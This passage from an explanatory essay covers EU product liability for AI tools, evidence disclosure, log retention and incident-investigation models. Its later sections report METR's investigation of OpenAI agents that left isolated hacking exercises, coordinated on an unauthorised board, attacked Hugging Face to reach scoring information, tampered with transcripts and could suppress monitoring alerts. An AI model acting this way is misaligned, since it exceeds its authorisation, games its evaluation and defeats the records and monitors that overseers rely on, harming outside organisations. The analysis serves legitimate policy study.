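Civil courts in much of Europe allow far less discovery, so a patient there may never see the vendor's files. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes this for claims about defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive under which it was disputed whether software was a product, and it counts all software as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's servers. The manufacturer is liable without fault, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

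Only individuals can claim, though an insurer or anyone else who has taken over their rights may sue in their place. The law covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. The law therefore covers a patient whose cancer was diagnosed late, but not someone whom a program unfairly rejected for a loan or a job.

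The vendor is the manufacturer of the drafting tool, and the model company may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The hospital and the doctor are not normally liable under this law, so a claim against them depends on national malpractice rules. The vendor could argue that the draft is only information, which the law does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper on similar grounds. The newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But the patient would say that the defect lies in the software that wrote the draft.

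The vendor also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because the exemption for later defects does not cover software updates under the manufacturer's control. It cannot reduce its liability to the patient by pointing to the doctor's 11 seconds, because a third party's carelessness does not lower a manufacturer's liability. Telling clinicians in its terms to verify every draft would not be enough to make a defective tool safe, and the law treats a user's foreseeable lapse of concentration as part of normal use. The model company has a better defence, because a component maker is exempt if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the template is part of that design.

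### Where and when it applies

The law covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 (corrected from "after 9 December" in the published text). If the vendor first sold its tool in 2025, the old rules apply unless the template edit came after the start date and was a "substantial modification", which can make the tool count as a new product. Where safety rules set no threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a greater or different hazard. An edit that triples the number of missed follow-ups increases the hazard, but the vendor would say that it did not change the tool's performance or purpose in kind.

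Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A person usually can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Austria misses the deadline, a patient there might have to persuade a court to interpret the existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

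The national versions will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for one of the presumptions described below. The directive does not expressly allow such variations, so the courts may have to decide whether they are valid.

### Disclosure under Article 9

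A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The patient would show the scan report and the plan, and ask for the two templates, the tests and the log entry. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends the hearing. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's preamble, this may include compiling new documents from existing data, so the vendor might have to supply a readable history of its edits instead of a database export.

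The Article 9 duty binds only the defendant, and national law governs evidence held by anyone else. If the patient sues only the vendor, the duty does not cover the hospital's log or the model company's records. The patient can still ask the hospital for a copy of their own personal data under EU data protection law. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that this right includes a free first copy of medical records, but it would not cover the vendor's template.

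### The presumptions in Article 10

A presumption lets a court treat one fact as proved because another has been proved, until the defendant shows otherwise. Article 10 contains five presumptions.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect | The vendor has template 13 but will not produce it |
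| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The law required the tool to log its operation, and it could not |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Doubtful, because a plausible but wrong draft is unlike a bottle that explodes |
| The tool was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A tool that drops follow-ups typically causes late diagnoses |
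| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The reruns point to the edit, but the original model version is gone |

Article 9 covers evidence the defendant has, so a vendor that deleted its log under a routine policy has not clearly failed to disclose anything. The patient would need to argue that the deletion itself should count as a failure to disclose, and the text gives little support for that.

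The second may help more, because the European Union's lawmakers wrote in the preamble that a product counts as breaking safety rules if it lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. However, the AI Act's logging duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a tool sold in the meantime can't breach them. The wording also concerns a tool that is unable to log, not a company that erased its logs.

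The last presumption is the most useful in a case about a language model. The preamble's example is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system, and the claimant need not explain what makes the system hard to understand. The patient would still have to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define. In the rerun example, the chance that the edit caused the bad draft was about 0.67. A court that normally demands a high degree of probability might reject that figure as proof but accept that it shows the link is likely.

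The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that a scan at three months would have revealed nothing, or that the old template failed just as often on this report. The second rebuttal requires the old template and the stored input, which the vendor could have deleted.

### The rules that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the breach had caused the AI system's output. The directive would have applied to the hospital, which the product liability law does not cover, and to harms such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify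 EU law.

The European Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during companies' tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if a charger exploded. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision.

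The charger is a poor example of what is missing, because from December the same liability rules will cover chargers and AI products in every state that has implemented them. A better argument is that those rules exclude some cases. They don't cover a company whose systems an agent has attacked, because it is not a natural person, and they may not cover a model still under test, because it may never have been placed on the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of parliament see a gap of this kind, with neither the public nor European businesses fully protected against companies' experiments. Kokalari's answer doesn't fill it, since the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives injured people no claim for compensation.

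### Privacy against preservation

The records that would help the patient are also sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose, and gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. A vendor can therefore defend an early deletion as complying with the law. But the GDPR also lets an organisation refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims. And it lets a person demand that an organisation keep data it would otherwise delete, if that person needs them for a claim. The patient can use this second right only if they learn about the missed nodule before the log is deleted.

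Zero-retention contracts go further, because the model company keeps no records that it could later delete. They are not spoliation, since the duty to preserve does not require a company to create records. If the vendor also kept no logs, the patient's lawyers would have only the hospital's records.

A court can order a company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. Several news publishers, led by the New York Times, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or developers with zero-retention agreements. It stopped applying to new chats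 on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Because of a lawsuit between companies, users could not rely on the "delete" button for more than four months. The hospital case would require preserving far less data. A letter from the patient's lawyers would identify one visit, and the templates contain no patient data. An independent expert could search the vendor's files for other patients' nodules that also disappeared after the edit, and report only totals. A good arrangement would be for the hospital to keep the exact input and draft in the patient's medical record, where strict access rules already apply, and for the vendor to keep every template. The model company could then delete its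 copies without harming anyone's case.

### Do presumptions lead to better logs?

Whether a company gains by deleting logs depends on what a court will assume when they are missing. Suppose full logs would prove a defect in 30 of 100 plausible claims against a vendor. If the logs are missing and patients have to prove everything themselves, perhaps 10 would win, so the vendor would lose 20 fewer cases by deleting. If courts instead presumed a defect whenever logs were missing, and the vendor rebutted the presumption in only 20 cases, it would lose 80, which is 50 more than with full logs. Only a vendor that would lose more than 80 cases with full logs would still gain by deleting them.

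The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described the general form of this argument in 1981. If buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, every seller whose quality is above the worst has a reason to disclose it. The argument works only if buyers know the seller has the information. A company that never collected it, or erased it early, can stay silent without raising suspicion.

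Neither legal system closes that gap. Rule 37(e) protects a company that deletes logs before it expects a lawsuit, and Article 10 more clearly penalises a defendant who withholds evidence than one who no longer has it. So the present rules give a careful company reason to keep proof of its habits, but they also give a company that doubts its product lawful reasons to choose the shortest retention period. Reed Smith advises companies to review their document retention before the new law takes effect, and a client could follow that advice by either lengthening or shortening its retention periods.

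German medical law handles missing records better. Doctors must record important treatment steps and keep the file for ten years, and if a required entry is missing, courts presume that the doctor did not take that step. Because the duty to record existed before anyone was harmed, the presumption applies whether or not the doctor meant to hide anything. A similar rule for AI tools could have courts presume that the template and model version behind a draft caused the error if the provider can't produce them. Its weakness is that it would also count against an honest small vendor that had lost its data in a server failure and had no other way to defend itself, though the vendor could have avoided this by keeping a second copy of each template elsewhere.

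Such a rule would be the opposite of the English presumption that computers work, and would put the burden on the side that could have kept better records.

### How far does strict liability replace the log?

Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness and so can do without most of the evidence about people, including the emails and test approvals that are hardest to obtain. The patient still needs the draft, the two templates and the model version to connect the harm to a defect. Article 10 lowers the standard of proof for this connection but does not eliminate it.

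Patients can also use evidence from each other's lawsuits. If one lawsuit establishes that a template dropped follow-ups, every patient whose draft came from that template can cite the finding. The preamble to the EU directive allows a court to treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, although this provision is meant for especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A later patient might then need little more from the log than the template's version number.

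The time limits make even that number hard to rely on. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. Where the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies, a vendor could remain liable for a draft for years after lawfully erasing the record of it.

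The companies also need the log to settle who pays what among themselves. When several are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full sum from any of them, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. If the vendor pays and wants the model company to share the cost, it has to show that the model was defective and not just badly instructed. For that it will need the stored prompt, the model's original output and the version that produced it. The presumptions in Article 10 exist to protect injured people, so they may not help the vendor in this second dispute.

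## Should the same record serve both blame and accident prevention?

The hospital's safety staff have as much reason to read the log as the patient's lawyers do. The lawyers want to establish who must pay for the delay, and the safety staff want to stop the tool from dropping another patient's nodule. Both need the two templates, the model version and an honest account from the doctor and the vendor's engineers. But a doctor who expects a safety interview to be quoted in court may say very little.

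### How accident investigators work

Accident investigators start by securing the records before anyone deletes or changes them. In the hospital case, they would copy the log and ask the vendor and the model company to suspend deletion and keep both templates and the model version. Then they would build a single timeline, starting long before the visit with the hospital's decision to buy the tool. They would use events that appear in two companies' logs to correct for differences between their clocks.

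Investigators then list rival explanations and work out what else each would have caused. If the transfer software cut off the scan report, other long reports from that week should also be incomplete. If the model company changed its model, other products built on it might have started dropping findings on the same day. If the template was responsible, the problem should have started when someone edited it. Investigators keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and there may be more than one.

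Investigators who find a mistake also want to know why it was easy to make and why nobody caught it. Ezell and colleagues describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which the aviation industry uses to sort causes into four levels. The table applies it to the hospital case, using the hypothetical workload and editing figures from earlier.

| Level | Possible finding | Possible remedy |
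|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The doctor accepted the draft without opening the scan report | Show the report beside the draft |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The doctor had 40 drafts a day and 20 minutes to check them | Allow an hour, or send fewer drafts |
| Unsafe supervision | Nobody noticed that the doctor had accepted 200 drafts without an edit | Review acceptance rates every month |
| Organisational influences | The vendor let engineers release template edits untested | Run every edit on old reports that list nodules |

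A court examines less of this, because it asks whether the parties named in the claim breached a duty and caused the harm. If the patient sues only the doctor, nobody may ever examine how the vendor released its edits. Investigators can recommend showing the report beside the draft even if leaving it out was a reasonable design, whereas a court cannot order a remedy against a defendant who did nothing wrong and is not strictly liable. Investigators can also leave a cause undetermined, but a court has to decide for one side, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

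### How aviation keeps the two apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Under the purpose clause, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions for other purposes. A country's authorities may release them only if they decide that the benefit outweighs the damage to the current investigation and future ones.

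American law limits the use of cockpit voice recordings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use them to penalise a crew. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, publishes transcripts of the relevant parts but never the audio. People suing an airline can obtain the recording only if a judge, after reviewing it in private, finds that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit who hears it.

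A federal statute also bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its conclusions but let lawyers use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give opinions about the cause. If Elaine Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial instead of settling, jurors could have learned that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, but not that the NTSB considered the operator's inattention the probable cause. The ban covers only damages suits, so it did not apply to the operator's prosecution.

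Companies take part in NTSB investigations by sending engineers, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB decides what to publish. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California because Tesla had released information about the crash before investigators had checked it.

### Just culture, hospitals and self-driving cars

Protecting every statement would also shelter people who behaved outrageously. Under a "just culture", employers do not punish honest mistakes and respond to risky habits with coaching and better working conditions, but they still discipline people for recklessness or deliberate harm. EU aviation law draws the line at gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The doctor's 11 seconds would probably count as a risky habit, particularly if colleagues worked at the same speed.

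Healthcare has borrowed the idea of protected disclosure. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and lawyers then generally can't obtain that analysis. The protection doesn't cover medical records or other original records the hospital keeps anyway. The patient's lawyers could therefore still get the log showing the 11 seconds, but not the safety committee's discussion of it. The Act protects healthcare providers, so the vendor's inquiry into its template would probably not qualify.

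In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, created in 2023, keeps what staff tell it confidential, with narrow exceptions such as a High Court order. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The Act lets them demand information from companies, and the police can still investigate the same crash. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

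### Does fear of punishment reduce reporting?

The best-known evidence comes from air traffic control. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment, and controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. In the Netherlands, prosecutors pursued controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport, and incident reports reportedly fell by about half. Both changes fit the idea that fear of punishment discourages reporting. But Denmark also made reporting compulsory at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the promise not to punish. The Dutch figure is a single before-and-after comparison, which can't rule out other causes.

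More reports also don't mean fewer accidents. In 1996, the management scholar Amy Edmondson found that among eight hospital units, those with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. If a hospital's reports double, the hospital may have become more dangerous or its staff may have become more willing to report errors, and managers can't tell which from the count alone.

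Openness does not necessarily bring more lawsuits, either. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in 2001. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that new lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that nobody will admit a mistake without legal immunity.

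### Investigating OpenAI's agents

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises, which each agent was supposed to solve alone in an isolated environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two people and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

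The investigators' two main records were the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning trace. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the times in between from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

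The transcripts were seriously incomplete at first. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, but the agents in them had written only about 30% of the messages on the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. The full set was clearly far more complete, although a sample of 100 can't rule out that one message in 20 came from an agent missing from it. The investigators didn't discover until this third visit that some agents had tampered with the transcripts.

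To infer why agents had joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons in their written reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the exercises were scored, or access to the scoring program | 97 |
| Solutions to their exercises, or records of other attempts | 89 |
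| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR cautiously concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scoring. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. One leading agent's behavior fits METR's conclusion, because it seemed to lose interest once others had found no link between Hugging Face and the exercises. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

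There is more direct evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Like any reasoning traces, these may be incomplete, but they are probably more informative than most because the agents used them to plan over hours or days.

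METR's method created other uncertainties. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent. In one case it described a deceptively labelled file change without making clear that the label was deceptive. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run on Sol, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

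The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts to try to fool the scoring program. Crash investigators don't normally have to check flight recorders for tampering by the aircraft itself. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would be harder to find.

OpenAI agreed the scope in advance and could redact anything not already public. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators did identify some preconditions for the behaviour. The exercises' creators estimated that 30% to 40% of them were impossible to solve in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts. But the investigators mostly could not examine the supervisory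 and organisational levels, which a crash investigation would normally reach. METR acknowledged that its worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

### The same events in a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the story of "rogue" AI systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

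The agents' motives matter less to this claim than what OpenAI's staff knew. METR's timeline has several entries on that point, though only as background. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and used it to leave each other messages. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July. It approved a restart the next day, and by 8 July agents were again exchanging messages. OpenAI could cite the pause and the new copy as reasonable care. The state could reply that OpenAI had seen the danger and restarted too soon. To decide, a court would need to know what the people who approved the restart had read and discussed, which the agents' transcripts do not contain.

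The state says it has struggled to get such records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but only 27 to the public. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

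METR's conclusions are public, but apart from a limited number of quotations, most of the transcripts behind them remain with OpenAI, so the published report doesn't give the state the underlying evidence. In aviation, the facts are public and the NTSB statute keeps the conclusions out of damages suits. No similar statute keeps METR's findings out of court, although California's lawyers would have to overcome a hearsay objection to use them as proof.

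Boone also reports that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and it later published research on how capable models become harder to supervise. Some lawyers at other AI companies may respond by advising their clients to publish less.

### Should AI incident records be protected?

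The argument for protection is strongest for near misses and for hazards that several companies share. If one vendor discovers that the instruction "list only findings that need action" makes models omit nodules, every vendor of a similar tool should hear about it that week. But a vendor that expects its warning to appear in a lawsuit has reason to change the wording without telling anyone, and it may also choose to log less. Reasoning traces are especially vulnerable, because a company whose models' written reasoning is often quoted in court might train the models to reveal less in it, which would make the record less useful to everyone.

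But injured people need evidence, and they usually have no other source. A protection that covered the vendor's templates, tests and complaint files would leave the patient with only a scan report and a bad plan. A company could also send every embarrassing document to its safety team to make it confidential.

The Horizon scandal offers evidence for both sides. In 2013, the Post Office began holding weekly calls about faults in Horizon, and its barrister learned of an instruction to shred the minutes. He advised that the Post Office had a duty to record and disclose such information. The instruction shows that fear of disclosure can lead people to destroy records. But a rule keeping the minutes confidential might have preserved them without helping the subpostmasters, who needed to read them.

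Software records much of an audit trail automatically, so that part, unlike a pilot's interview, doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to be candid. A legal duty to keep automatic logs would protect them better than confidentiality. The case for confidentiality is much stronger for what a doctor tells a safety investigator about skipping a scan report, or what an engineer admits about skipping a test.

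### Open facts and protected analysis

Under the aviation compromise, the patient's lawyers in the hospital case would get the log, both templates, the model version and any test results that existed before the harm. No one could use the safety investigators' interviews or conclusions in a damages suit. The lawyers could still question the doctor and the engineers under oath, so protecting the interviews would not hide the underlying facts.

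The line between fact and analysis is less clear for AI systems than for aircraft. Suppose safety investigators had produced the rerun counts for the two templates. Their statement that the edit probably caused the bad draft looks like analysis, but the counts, which look like facts, also depend on someone's choice of model version, settings and rule for what qualifies as an error. The labels in METR's table of motives depend even more on judgement. A sensible rule would be to release the counts with everything needed to repeat them, so that each side's expert could rerun the test and draw their own conclusion.

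A related American rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars parties from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. If the vendor restored the old template the day after hearing about the patient, the patient's lawyers could not present that as an admission of fault. Most courts do not extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so the vendor's internal report on what went wrong could still be used as evidence unless another protection applied.

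The compromise fails if a company can protect facts by relabelling them as analysis. Keeping original records outside the protection, as the American patient safety law does, partly prevents this. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection from a company that deletes or withholds the underlying records. Investigators should be able to examine organisational causes without the company's permission, which METR needed.

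### Serious-incident reports in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the national authority that supervises the market. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. That last duty would have protected the vendor's template and model version.

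The authority that receives the report can also order corrections and support a fine. Article 73 has no clause excluding blame, as Annex 13 does, and it doesn't separate the facts from the provider's analysis. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nobody has defined the precise goal of incident reporting, which could be to reproduce an incident or to supply evidence for audits and liability. They suggest that companies prepare for forensic use from the start, since investigators may need records that meet a court's standards.

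A likely causal link triggers the vendor's duty to report, and can also help a patient obtain a presumption under the new product liability law. A frank report to the authority could therefore help the patient win if a court ordered the vendor to disclose its copy. The vendor's lawyers would probably advise it to wait until the fifteenth day and report in the vaguest acceptable words. Splitting the report would give the vendor less reason to do this. The vendor would send the template history, the affected version and the number of similar complaints as facts open to the patient, and would separately send its provisional analysis of the cause, which no one could use in a claim for damages.

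The duty may not apply to the drafting tool. If the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device rules govern reports of injury. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 73 applies, well before the Act's logging duties begin. Until they do, a provider may have to explain an incident without having been required to keep the records needed to do so.

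Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, including a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Its definition of lost control covers cases that cause death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injured nobody may fall outside it. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, so someone harmed by a similar incident would learn of a report only if the company or the state chose to mention it.
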